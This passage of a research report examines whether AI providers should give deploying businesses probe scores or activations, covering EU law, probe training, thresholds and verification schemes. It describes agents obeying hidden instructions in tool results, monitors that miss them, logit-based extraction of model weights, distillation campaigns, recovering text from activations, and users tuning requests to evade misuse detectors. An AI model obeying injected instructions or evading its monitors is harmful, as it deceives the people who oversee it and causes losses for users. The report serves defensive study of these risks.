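| Hurel and colleagues | Evaluation companies and independent researchers | Nothing specified |
| Brundage and colleagues | Auditors | Summarized or redacted audit reports |
| *Model access for third-parties* | The safety community outside AI companies | Nothing specified |
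| OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6 | Four red-teaming organizations and AISI | The ordinary product |

None of these proposes that a provider send activations, probe scores or classifier labels to the businesses that build on its model, and no other published structured-access proposal seems to either. Shevlane's original idea covered customers, and Charnock and colleagues name them among the people whose trust better evaluations would earn, but in both cases the deeper access goes to someone else.

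The omission is partly because most of the proposals address how outsiders can check a developer's claims about a model, which is a job for a few experts working for a limited time. Checking individual conversations is a different job, which has to be done every time the model runs. The proposals contain no argument for keeping customers out, and the omission isn't evidence that sharing signals with them would be a bad idea.

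*Silent Updates* (2026) addresses customers' concerns more directly. It scores companies on what they disclose about changes to a model after release, covering nine that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven that host other companies' models. The criteria include version numbers, changelogs, notice before a model is withdrawn, and support for monitoring. A company that sells access to its own models can score up to 37 points. One person did the scoring, and an audit then checked whether the scores were consistent and supported by the evidence.

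Notice of changes is a modest demand, but any sharing of internal signals would depend on it. A provider that replaced the model behind an API would have to retrain its probes, and the new scores might not mean the same as the old ones. If the provider didn't tell customers, a bank that held every payment with a score above 0.8 could end up holding far too many, or almost none, without knowing why. Bucknall and Trager similarly asked for stable versions so that researchers could finish work on a model after a newer one came out.

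### What EU law gives a business that builds on a model

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the amended Act). It therefore covers OpenAI and Anthropic. Article 53 requires these companies to give information to any business that intends to build their models into its own AI system. The information must be good enough for the business to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet its own duties under the Act. The companies can still protect their trade secrets.

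Under Annex XII of the Act, the documentation must cover at least the model's intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the release date, the architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the tools needed for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. Companies that sign the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice also agree to answer requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

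All of this describes the model in general, so the provider can write it once and update it when the model changes, whereas a probe score applies only to a particular request. Article 53 might also require figures on how often the provider's safety classifiers miss harmful content, since a business could reasonably call this a limitation of the product. But it is hard to read the article as requiring the provider to report what its classifiers found in one of the bank's conversations.

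The bank's rights also depend on how it got its assistant. If it built the assistant on GPT-6 Astra, it is a downstream provider and can ask OpenAI for the documentation. If it bought a finished assistant from a software company, the Act calls it a deployer, and the documentation goes to the software company instead. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as models with systemic risk, must report serious incidents involving those models to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but this duty doesn't include telling customers.

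The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not roll back any rules already in force, so the duty to inform downstream providers remains.

California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, has a similar effect on customers. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. Customers can read these documents, but the law gives them no access to the model.

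### What the rules give evaluators and the Commission

For models with systemic risk, the voluntary Code of Practice gives outside evaluators much more than documentation. Hurel and colleagues say it covers access, where appropriate, to internal components and to versions without safety measures. For monitoring after release, Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring companies to let evaluators use the versions with the fewest safety measures and see those versions' reasoning traces. They also note that under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations.

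The Code recognizes three standards of appropriate access: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On that reading, a company could satisfy the Code at AL1 without showing anyone its activations, although they warn that following best practice won't always be enough.

The Commission has stronger powers because it doesn't need a company's agreement. Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the provider is following the rules if the documents the Office requested don't settle the matter. According to the European Commission's guide to the provision, *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses can be fined.

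A regulation that took effect on August 10, 2026 sets out the procedure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, requires each decision to specify the technical means, tools and components to which the provider must give access, and the time limit. The Commission can also set minimum speed and capacity requirements, which would rule out an interface too slow to use. When the regulation was still a draft, the law firm CMS noted that access could extend to model weights and the infrastructure hosting the model. Anyone with access to both could read the model's activations, and the word "components" seems broad enough to cover activations directly.

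The following table compares the position of each party under EU rules.

| Party | Basis | What it gets | Does this reach internal signals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business that builds a system on the model | Article 53 | Documentation, with more on request | No |
| Business that builds a high-risk system | Article 25 | A contract that sets out the information and technical access it needs | Only if the contract includes them |
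| Business that uses a finished high-risk system | Article 13 | Instructions for use | No |
| Outside evaluators | Code of Practice | Access to the model, information and time | Yes, where appropriate |
| The Commission and its experts | Article 92 | Whatever access its decision specifies | Probably |

### The nearest thing to a right for deployers

Article 25 is the only one of these rules that mentions technical access for a business building on someone else's technology. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that decide whether a person is creditworthy. The company that builds such a system must have a written agreement with its component suppliers. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. The article exempts suppliers of free, open-source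 components other than general-purpose models, which implies that the duty covers models.

Suppose the bank used a closed model to assess loan applications. It would have to ensure that the system was accurate, kept logs and allowed a person to oversee it. If the bank could meet one of these duties only with a probe score, it could argue that the score was necessary technical access and belonged in the contract. This argument would be hard to win at present, because the bank would have to show that text classifiers, repeated questions and human checks weren't enough. Few studies have compared probes with strong alternatives like these. The provider could also refuse to supply a model for assessing loans.

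The payments agent and the help assistant probably wouldn't qualify, since paying invoices and answering clients' questions aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. For those systems, the bank can get internal signals only if the provider chooses to offer them.

The July 2026 amendments also delayed Article 25's duties for uses on the high-risk list, including credit assessment, by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. The Act allows the AI Office to draft voluntary model terms for these contracts, and those terms could specify which signals a provider should pass on and in what form.

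## In what forms could a provider share internal signals?

A provider could share internal signals in at least five forms, from a yes-or-no flag to the activations themselves. No major provider is known to offer customers any of these, although open software already handles most of the steps involved. The table orders them by how much they reveal about what happened inside the model.

| Form | What the customer sends | What the provider returns | Who trains the detector | Who sets the threshold | After a model update |
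|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | An ordinary request | Yes or no | Provider | Provider | Provider retrains it |
| Coarse score | An ordinary request | A level, such as low, medium or high | Provider | Provider sets the levels, and the customer chooses which to act on | Provider retrains it and resets the levels |
| Menu of probes | A request that names the probes it wants | A number for each probe | Provider | Customer | Provider retrains them, and the customer rechecks its thresholds |
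| Customer-trained probe | Labeled examples, then requests that name the probe | A number | Provider's server, from the customer's examples | Customer | Server retrains it, and the customer may need new labels |
| Raw activations | A request that names layers and tokens | Long lists of numbers | Customer | Customer | Customer starts again |

### How much data each form involves

Take a model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192 that stores each activation in two bytes. For each token, the activations of all layers take up

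60 × 8,192 × 2 = 983,040 bytes

or about 1 megabyte. A thousand tokens take about 1 gigabyte, while a probe score takes 4 bytes per token. The next table applies these figures to the bank's payments agent, which uses 22,000 tokens per invoice and handles 10,000 invoices a day.

| What the provider returns | Per token | Per invoice | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of all layers | 983 kilobytes | 21.6 gigabytes | 216 terabytes |
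| Activations of one layer | 16 kilobytes | 360 megabytes | 3.6 terabytes |
| The 32 strongest SAE features | 192 bytes | 4.2 megabytes | 42 gigabytes |
| A probe score for every token | 4 bytes | 88 kilobytes | 880 megabytes |
| One probe score per payment | – | 4 bytes | 40 kilobytes |

Sending all the activations would fill a 20-gigabit-per-second connection all day. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF, which runs experiments next to the model, with Petals, a system that sends activations to the user's machine and back. NDIF was much faster for experiments that changed activations. Their network carried about 60 megabytes a second, and at that speed the activations for one invoice would take six minutes to arrive. A customer could reasonably ask for raw activations from a few hundred past cases for research, but the detector has to run on the provider's servers for live monitoring.

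### Flags, levels and menus

If the provider returns a flag, the bank sends its request as usual and gets one extra field in the response, which is true if the probe's score exceeded the provider's threshold. The red-teamers who saw GPT-5.6's classifier labels in real time had something similar. A flag doesn't show whether a payment's score was just under the threshold. The provider should also return the detector's version number, so that the bank can tell a change in the detector from a change in the agent.

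A coarse score gives the customer some choice. The provider could define "high" as the top 0.1% of scores on a fixed set of reference conversations and "medium" as the next 1%. Recomputing these cutoffs for each new model would keep the levels' meaning roughly stable. The bank could hold every payment marked "high" and any payment over $10,000 marked "medium". The share of the bank's own traffic at each level might be quite different from these percentages, just as Google's probe flagged harmless questions about security far more often than ordinary prompts.

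With a menu, the customer names the probes it wants in each request and sets a threshold for each probe. The vLLM plug-in that Ko and colleagues maintain already has most of the functions this requires. A configuration file lists the layers and tokens to capture, the software returns the captured values with the reply, and an analyzer turns them into a score. One of the plug-in's demonstrations would suit the payments agent because it estimates, before the agent acts, the probability that the next action will follow an instruction hidden in a tool's result. The demonstration's accuracy on real invoices is unknown.

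Many customers could use different probes at once. *vLLM-Lens*, another tool for the same serving engine, can apply several interpretability techniques in a single batch of requests. Even a hundred linear probes would add almost nothing to the model's own computation.

### Training a probe on the customer's examples

A menu covers only the risks the provider has thought of, but a customer-trained probe can cover the bank's own risks, such as misread invoices. Customer-trained probes are also the most developed of the five options, because open tools already carry out nearly every step.

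The bank would start by uploading past transcripts, each ending just before the payment. It would label a transcript 1 if staff later corrected the amount and 0 if the amount was right. The transcripts would lack the model's hidden reasoning. If the bank had kept OpenAI's encrypted copies of that reasoning, it could upload those too, and OpenAI could rerun exactly the same tokens.

A few hundred examples may be enough to train a probe. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on an open-weight model with 10 to 590 artificial conversations. Probes for high-stakes situations leveled off at 110 to 170 examples, and most probes for harmful replies leveled off at 110 to 350. Probes for whether a reply followed the user's instructions needed at least 350.

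The gap came mainly from how varied each subject was. For any one kind of conversation, a probe typically made half its possible improvement with 7 to 11 examples of that kind. Examples of one kind of high-stakes situation also helped the probe detect the others, but examples of one kind of instruction-following helped much less with other kinds. Misread invoices are probably closer to the instruction-following case, since examples of missed discounts may do little to help a probe detect confused currencies. The bank should therefore tag its examples by type of mistake and test whether a probe trained on one type detects the others.

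The provider's server would then run the examples through the model, save the activations and fit the probe. Running 500 examples of 22,000 tokens each would use 11 million input tokens, which cost $110 at GPT-6 Astra's list price. Saving the activations from all layers for the last 32 tokens of each example would take about 16 gigabytes, and none of this data would have to leave the provider.

*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) describes probes built for one task, detecting insecure code. For each of five models, the researchers tried different layers, ways of combining tokens and training settings, and chose among them by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. On 152 code samples kept out of training, the probes were right 72% to 77% of the time. The same models, asked directly for a yes or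 no, did about as well as chance. The test samples came from the same collection as the training data, so the probes might do worse on a company's own code.

After training, the bank needs results on examples that the server didn't use to fit the probe. lmprobe's open-source *Language Model Probe Library* shows what these results could include. A user supplies positive and negative examples, fits a probe and gets its accuracy, precision, recall and AUROC on a test set. For comparison, the package also trains simple baselines on the same examples, including ones that use only word counts or text length.

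The provider should train the probes itself and keep the weights secret. If customers could upload weights, a customer could send 8,192 probes for the same layer, each with a weight of 1 in a different position and 0 everywhere else, and the scores would be the raw activations. Limiting the number of probes and rounding their scores would reduce what a customer could learn from probes the provider trains.

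### Choosing a threshold

A probe with a high AUROC can still be useless at the threshold a customer needs. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) includes a test in which an agent encountered hidden instructions in tool results and tried each task ten times. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had obeyed the instructions at least once. Other monitors in the same test, set for 10% false alarms, produced 19% to 20%. The sample was slightly smaller than planned. On two other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with text did better, catching 64% and 72% of bad cases at the 5% setting.

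The bank can work out how many correct payments it needs for setting a threshold. Suppose it uses the highest score among m correct payments that played no part in training. More than a share α of all correct payments will exceed this threshold only if none of the m came from that top share, which has a probability of at most (1 − α)^m. To keep this risk below δ, the bank needs

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

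For a false-alarm rate of 5% and a risk of 5%, m is 59. At the same risk, a rate of 1% takes 299 correct payments, and a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995. The payments have to be independent, so 299 invoices from one supplier wouldn't be enough. They also can't be used to estimate how many mistakes the probe will catch.

The threshold must apply to the whole payment. If the agent takes ten steps per invoice and the probe scores each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is

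1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

if the errors are independent. The bank should therefore take the highest score from each past payment and set the threshold on those.

### What a model update does to the probe

Small changes in how the provider serves the model shouldn't matter much. The number of requests the server processes together (the batch size) changes from moment to moment and slightly alters the activations. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that, in tests of 768 probes, changes in batch size and numerical precision were harmless for a fixed input.

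Changes to the weights matter more. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open-weight models and reused them after various updates. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases, compared with 43% for fine-tuning with adapters. Probes that detect personal information were the most fragile, which would matter to a bank. In a follow-up test, realigning the updated model's activations with the original's fixed all 111 damaged cases without new labels. But these updates kept the same architecture, so the result doesn't cover a switch to a new generation of models.

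When the provider replaces a model, the server can rerun the bank's examples on the new one, train a new probe and send a new report before the old model is retired. This works if the labels describe the text, such as whether an invoice contains hidden instructions. Labels that record which invoices the old model misread may not suit the new model, which may read those invoices correctly and misread others. If the new model handles 10,000 payments on its first day and errs on 1% of them, it will make 100 mistakes that day, but the bank may take weeks to find them.

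Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, offer a way to carry a probe over without new labels. Both models process the same few hundred texts, called anchors. The probe's inputs are then the angles between the current activation h and each anchor's activation aᵢ:

θᵢ = arccos(h·aᵢ / (‖h‖ ‖aᵢ‖))

300 anchors give 300 angles, regardless of the model's width. Rotating the residual stream makes an ordinary probe fail but does not change these angles.

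On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC's margin over chance (0.5) in each group of tests. At 85%, a probe that scored 0.90 on its original model would score 0.84 on the new one. Some transfers failed completely. Transferred probes that predicted whether a mathematical solution would be correct scored 0.52 on gpt-oss-20b, while probes trained on that model scored about 0.79. Losses were also larger at low false-alarm rates. The bank could use a transferred probe while it collects new labels, but only after testing it on the new model.

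With anchors, the bank could also keep its labeled invoices private by training the probe on an open-weight model it runs itself and sending the provider only the finished probe and the anchor texts. In one test, a probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained directly on the larger model.

### Outsiders already run code on hosted models

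NDIF shows that people outside the organization hosting a model can train and run probes on it. NDIF's *Get Started* says researchers can use an API key to get free access to large open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. lmprobe's *Remote Execution* says the package can train a probe on Llama 3.1 70B through NDIF with a few changed settings. *Remote Execution* also warns that access is limited to users in the United States and that the remote mode isn't fully tested.

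NDIF runs on Delta, a publicly funded computing cluster at the University of Illinois, and serves public models to researchers. A commercial provider, by contrast, has to serve paying customers quickly and keep each customer's data separate.

Security is the largest gap. By default, NDIF's server software treats every request as trusted and runs the user's code in the same process as the model. A stricter setting gives each untrusted request its own process, but according to the documentation this is "process separation, not a security boundary." A company with secret weights would need much stronger protection before it ran customers' code. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Anthropic's internal research tool Garçon also ran arbitrary code, and each user needed a separate copy of the model for safety.

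A customer-trained probe avoids most of this problem because the customer uploads labeled examples, not code. The provider runs its own training program, which produces a list of numbers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider even their more flexible design technically feasible for companies to support on closed models, and they encourage commercial providers to adopt it.

### Checking that a reported score is real

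The bank can't recompute a closed model's probe score, but it could occasionally send invoices with known problems and see whether the scores rise. It could also compare past scores with the payments that staff later corrected. If 20% of high-scoring payments and 0.5% of the rest turn out to be wrong, the score is useful whether it came from a probe or a text classifier.

These checks are slow to reveal changes, so if a provider switched to a cheaper detector or ran a cheaper model than the one it advertised, customers might not notice until mistakes had accumulated. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) proposes a way to detect a substituted model sooner. The provider first commits to a record of SAE features and later opens parts of it for inspection.

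The provider publishes which layer and SAE it uses. While it serves a request, it records the 32 strongest features for each token. For each token, it then hashes those features together with the model's name and the hashes of the request and reply. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the data changes. The provider hashes these fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one 32-byte value remains. It sends this value, the root of a Merkle tree, with the reply.

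Only then does the customer pick random tokens to inspect. The provider reveals the features for those tokens and the other hashes needed to recompute the root, which takes ten hashes per token for a 1,000-token reply. If the result matches the root, the provider hasn't changed the features since it sent the reply. The customer then compares each revealed strength fⱼ with a reference value μⱼ from the advertised model, relative to that feature's normal variation σⱼ:

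z = average of |fⱼ − μⱼ| / σⱼ

A z above the threshold suggests a different model.

In an earlier scheme called SVIP, the customer requests internal values after the reply, so a dishonest provider can answer users with a cheaper model and run the advertised one only for inspections. In Liu's comparison, a scheme of that type missed all 11 substitute models, while the new scheme caught them all. It even caught a small model trained to imitate the advertised model's features, which scored 4.19 against a threshold of 1.51. Recording the features added at most 2.1% to processing time when the server handled requests in batches of 32.

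### What the commitment proves

If the hash function is secure, the root proves that the provider fixed its list of features before it knew which tokens the customer would inspect. As Liu acknowledges, it doesn't prove that the features came from the computation that produced the reply. A provider could write the reply with a model that needs less computation, then run the advertised model on the same text to get the features. On the one system Liu tested, this saved only about 3% of the running time, so a provider would have little reason to do it. Trusted hardware that certifies which program it ran could verify where the features came from.

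The evidence that the comparison works is statistical and comes from three open-weight models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. For the smallest model, Liu set the threshold at the highest score in 112 honest runs, so none of those runs could exceed it. By the formula for m above, 112 runs support only the claim that the false-alarm rate is below about 2.6%. Liu didn't test attackers who retrain an entire model to match the references.

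The reference values also come from 96 fixed prompts, so a token in an ordinary invoice need not match them even when the provider runs the right model. Liu calculates that any forged list of 32 features would score at least 37 against the full set of references, which involve 1,472 different features. This calculation depends only on the list's length, so an honest list would fail the same comparison. The low scores for honest lists therefore seem to come from runs on the reference prompts themselves. A customer would have to mix those prompts into its traffic, and because they are public, a dishonest provider could recognize them and run the advertised model only for them. Liu leaves secret references to future work.

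With a closed model, the customer also needs a trustworthy source for the reference values. A provider that supplied them could compute them with the cheaper model. An auditor with white-box access could record them instead, and do so again after each update.

Liu's scheme checks which model ran, but a provider could extend it to cover probe scores. Suppose the payment probe is linear and uses only the 32 recorded features, and the provider commits to the probe's weights in advance. For any token the bank inspects, the provider could reveal the features and weights, and the bank could recompute the score from them. The bank would then know that the score followed from the recorded features, but it still wouldn't know whether those features came from the payment.

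## Should providers give deployers internal signals?

The case for sharing is strongest for scores about the deployer's own risks, such as the chance that a payment is wrong, and weakest for raw activations. Raw activations can reveal text that the provider hides and also show part of the model's design. A score computed on the provider's server reveals far less. Its main drawbacks are that customers may trust it too much and that the provider has to rebuild the detector for each new model.

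Few people have argued about this in print. Stanley makes the most direct case for sharing in *Anthropic's Activation Oracles*. Stanley also advises businesses that can't get raw activations to ask providers for risk scores with proof of their origin, notices when a vetted internal monitor fires, records that let them reproduce an incident, and limited interfaces for audits.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't seem to have published reasons for or against giving customers probe scores. Enterprise users haven't made much of a public case either. Tatsat and Shater at Barclays built their probes on open-weight models, so they didn't need a provider's permission. Most of the relevant evidence comes from work on audits and model theft that wasn't about ordinary customers.

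### Deployers answer for failures they can't see

If the payments agent sends money to the wrong account, the bank has to compensate its client and explain what happened, but only the provider can see what the model computed. Reading the model's reasoning is becoming a weaker substitute for seeing its internals. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the GPT-6 Astra model card on a substantial decrease, compared with earlier models, in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning.

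A provider could answer that it already watches the activations and can stop the agent itself. This is a good answer for dangers the provider has planned for, but the provider doesn't know that the bank forbids investment advice or that a particular supplier always gives a discount. The customer may also learn little when the provider steps in. OpenAI says that on mobile, or under zero data retention, it can't explain in detail what it detected, and it recommends that the user review the work the agent has already done.

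A flag or a coarse score would help with risks that many customers share, such as hidden instructions in a document. Only a customer-trained probe or access to raw activations could cover the bank's own rules. Either way, the argument for sharing signals depends on them catching mistakes that a text monitor misses, and nobody has yet shown this for wrong payments.

### Thresholds and false alarms

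Customers also need different thresholds. Suppose a score gives the probability p that an action is wrong, a check by an employee costs c, and a missed mistake costs L. The check is worth making when

pL > c, or p > c/L

If each check costs $10, a business that could lose $10,000 from a bad action should check every action with more than a 0.1% chance of being bad, while one that could lose $50 should check only those above 20%. A provider that set a single threshold for both would be wrong for at least one of them. A yes-or-no flag has this problem, and a coarse score reduces it. A numerical score removes it if the business first compares past scores with results to learn what probability each score represents.

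Scores also help explain false alarms. If the bank rewrites its instructions to the agent and the number of held payments triples, it can run the same harmless invoices with the old and new instructions and compare the scores. With flags alone, it would need many more invoices to see a difference, because most harmless invoices produce no flag either way.

### A second party to check the provider's claims

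Charnock and colleagues argue that outside access makes a company's safety claims easier to verify and makes it harder for the company to report only its best results. They have evaluators in mind, but customers know how real cases turned out, which evaluators usually don't.

Suppose a provider says its probe catches 80% of misread invoices, and the bank finds that it caught 60 of the last 100. If the claim were true, the standard error would be

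√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 4 percentage points

so the result is five standard errors too low. The bank could show that the claim doesn't hold for its invoices without seeing any activations. A flag would be enough for this test.

Outputs that leak a model's design can also help customers check on the provider. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used API outputs to estimate that the width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo was about 4,096, and showed that the same kind of analysis can detect certain model updates. A provider that closes such a leak therefore also removes one way for customers to find out whether it has changed the model.

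### What API outputs revealed in 2024

In the same month, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an ordinary API could expose some of a closed model's weights. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the last weight matrix of two older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

The attack works because a model's vocabulary is much larger than its width. For each prompt, the last matrix, W, turns a list g of h numbers into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose an attacker collects the logits for n prompts as the columns of a matrix Q:

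Q = W · [g₁ g₂ … gₙ]

Each column may hold 100,000 numbers, but they are all computed from only h numbers, so Q can't have more than h independent columns. Once the attacker has used more than h prompts, further columns are combinations of earlier ones, and the point at which this starts gives the width, h. Finding the width of the open-weight model Pythia 1.4B, which is 2,048, took slightly more than 2,048 prompts. A standard decomposition of Q then gives W multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix.

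OpenAI's API returned only the top five logprobs, but its logit bias setting let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used this setting to bring other tokens into the top five and so worked out the logits for the whole vocabulary. Finding the width of one version of gpt-3.5-turbo cost about $200. They estimated that extracting the full matrix would cost about $2,000, but they didn't do it.

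OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive, using defenses like those the paper suggests. One defense is to forbid requests that combine logit bias with logprobs, since the attack is about ten times cheaper with both. Adding noise to the logits also works but can make them less useful. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes a more targeted version, in which a secret hash of the model's hidden values determines the noise. An attacker can average out random noise by repeating a query, but this noise is the same every time.

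The finding mattered more as a warning than for the weights it exposed. In gpt-oss-120b, the last matrix holds about 579 million of the model's roughly 117 billion weights, or half a percent. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers and no immediate practical use for the stolen layer.

A customer with raw activations could skip the first part of the attack, because they could find the model's width by counting the numbers in an activation vector. A small set of probe scores wouldn't reveal the width. Scores from 20 linear probes on one layer form a table with at most 20 independent columns, whether the width is 2,880 or 8,192. The provider would have to limit the number of probes per customer, since a customer with thousands of probes could repeat the 2024 attack on the scores.

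### Copying a model's abilities

A competitor can gain more by distillation, training its own model on another model's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. The online journal Just Security describes similar reports from OpenAI and Google about their models.

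These campaigns didn't need access to the model's internals. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and Xu, 2026) compares six extraction attacks and ten defenses for APIs that return only text. Its tests include attackers who paraphrase the protected replies, or translate them into another language and back, before training on them.

In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much different outputs help someone copy a model. They trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then trained copies of the original model on the improved model's outputs and measured how much of the gain each copy recovered.

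| What the copier received | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|
| Logits of the highest-scoring tokens | 12% |
| Logits of all tokens | 56% |
| Written solutions | 96% |

This suggests that one extra score per reply would help a copier very little, because the reply itself is much more useful. But the logits in the first two rows covered only the text of the problems, so the comparison is better evidence that worked solutions are valuable than that logits are harmless. The copies also started from the same base model as the original, which a competitor usually can't arrange. Nie and colleagues didn't test activations, so their results can't show how much raw activations would add.

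Hurel and colleagues rate read access to a model's internals as a high risk for model theft and ordinary querying as a medium one. But their read access category includes the weights as well as the activations, and the theft they describe is copying the weights. The high rating is therefore weak evidence about the risk of sharing activations alone, and weaker evidence about the risk of sharing scores.

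### Recovering text from activations

Sharing raw activations is harder to defend on privacy grounds. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard language models, different prompts almost certainly produce different activations at the last token. The proof uses the same property of real-analytic functions as Mishra and colleagues' proof about steering. No two prompts had the same activations in billions of comparisons on six models, so the rounding in real computers didn't seem to matter.

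An activation therefore contains enough information to identify the whole prompt, at least in principle. Nikolaou and colleagues recover the prompt in practice by working from the first token to the last. The activation at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so once the earlier tokens are known, a program can try possible next tokens until one reproduces the observed activation. The method needs the model's weights and the activations at every position of one layer. Nikolaou and colleagues list an API that exposes these activations among the ways an attacker could obtain them.

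Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran this method on 100 ten-token prompts with GPT-2, a small older model, and recovered every prompt exactly, at 0.65 seconds per token. Their own, slower method recovered up to 97.5% of prompts. They concluded that GPT-2's last-layer activations are as sensitive as the input text.

Customers of a closed model may be able to turn its activations back into text without having its weights. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, consider an outside auditor who can see activations but not weights. The auditor collects activations for its own texts and trains a second model to translate activations back into text. For prompts of about 1,000 tokens, this scored 81.6 out of 100 on a measure of how many tokens it recovered correctly. With the weights, Dong and colleagues scored 86.9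 on a 4,112-token medical conversation, using activations from the middle of a Llama 3 model. They tried four defenses, including rounding the activations and adding noise. None stopped the auditor's attack without also making the model much less useful.

The bank would learn nothing new by recovering its own invoice. The provider would be more concerned about the hidden reasoning trace, which the model also processes as text. A customer who received activations for those tokens might be able to reconstruct the trace, and so might a competitor posing as a customer. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a closed model. Withholding the trace's activations might not be enough, because later activations also depend on the trace. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that even one later activation identifies the trace in principle, but they leave efficient recovery of text from a single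 activation to future work.

A single 32-bit score for the whole payment has room for less than two tokens' worth of information, since choosing one token from gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary takes up to 17.6 bits. A full-precision score for every token would be riskier, because it could hold enough information to identify each token. Scores with only three levels would carry at most 1.6 bits each. The provider should therefore return one score per payment, or coarse scores if the customer needs one for every token.

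### Privacy between customers

If activations are as sensitive as text, anyone who stores them has to protect them like text. For example, when a software company runs assistants for several banks, a file of activations that reached the wrong bank could expose another bank's conversations. Under zero data retention, a provider that deleted the text but kept the activations would still have much of what it promised to delete.

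Scores fit such promises better because a server can compute a score during the request and discard the activations immediately. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes a preview with a similar aim, OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which provides monitoring under zero data retention.

Customer-trained probes create a different privacy problem. To retrain the bank's probe on a new model, the provider needs the bank's labeled invoices again. Either the provider stores them, which a strict data policy may forbid, or the bank uploads them for every update. The provider also shouldn't use one bank's invoices to improve another bank's probe without the first bank's permission.

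### Keeping misuse detectors private

People could use scores from a misuse detector to adjust their requests until they avoided detection. This is a good reason to keep detectors for weapons and cyberattacks private, but it applies less to a probe for misread invoices, because the bank has no reason to evade its own detector. The bank should still avoid showing the scores to people who send it invoices, some of whom may be fraudsters.

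The two kinds of detector can overlap, as when a security company wants a score for the same activity that the provider's misuse detector covers. In these cases, the provider could offer delayed reports, such as a weekly count of flagged requests in each category. That would help the customer find out why its work was being blocked without revealing the result for any particular request. The bank's own probe has to return its score immediately, because a delayed report would come too late to stop a payment. The provider would also have to reject training examples that would turn a customer's probe into a copy of a misuse detector.

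### Rate limits and vetting

Rate limits on individual accounts would do little against an organized attacker. The campaigns that Anthropic reported spread 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. A limit low enough to stop the average fraudulent account would also block the bank's agent on its first morning, because the agent handles 10,000 invoices a day.

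*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats extraction as a traffic-monitoring problem. Each request may look reasonable, and the suspicious pattern appears only over many requests. To find a pattern spread across accounts, the provider has to compare traffic from different customers. Carlini and colleagues point out that pooling queries like this carries privacy risks.

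Vetting customers is more promising. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and such networks replace accounts as fast as Anthropic bans them. That would be much harder if each account needed a signed contract and a check of the company behind it. The contract could also ban customers from using the signals to train a competing model, much as Hurel and colleagues recommend for evaluators. Vetting can't rule out a dishonest employee or a stolen login, and it would exclude small businesses that can't afford the process. Vetting makes sense for customer-trained probes, but a provider could offer everyone a coarse prompt-injection score without it.

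### Trusting a weak detector too much

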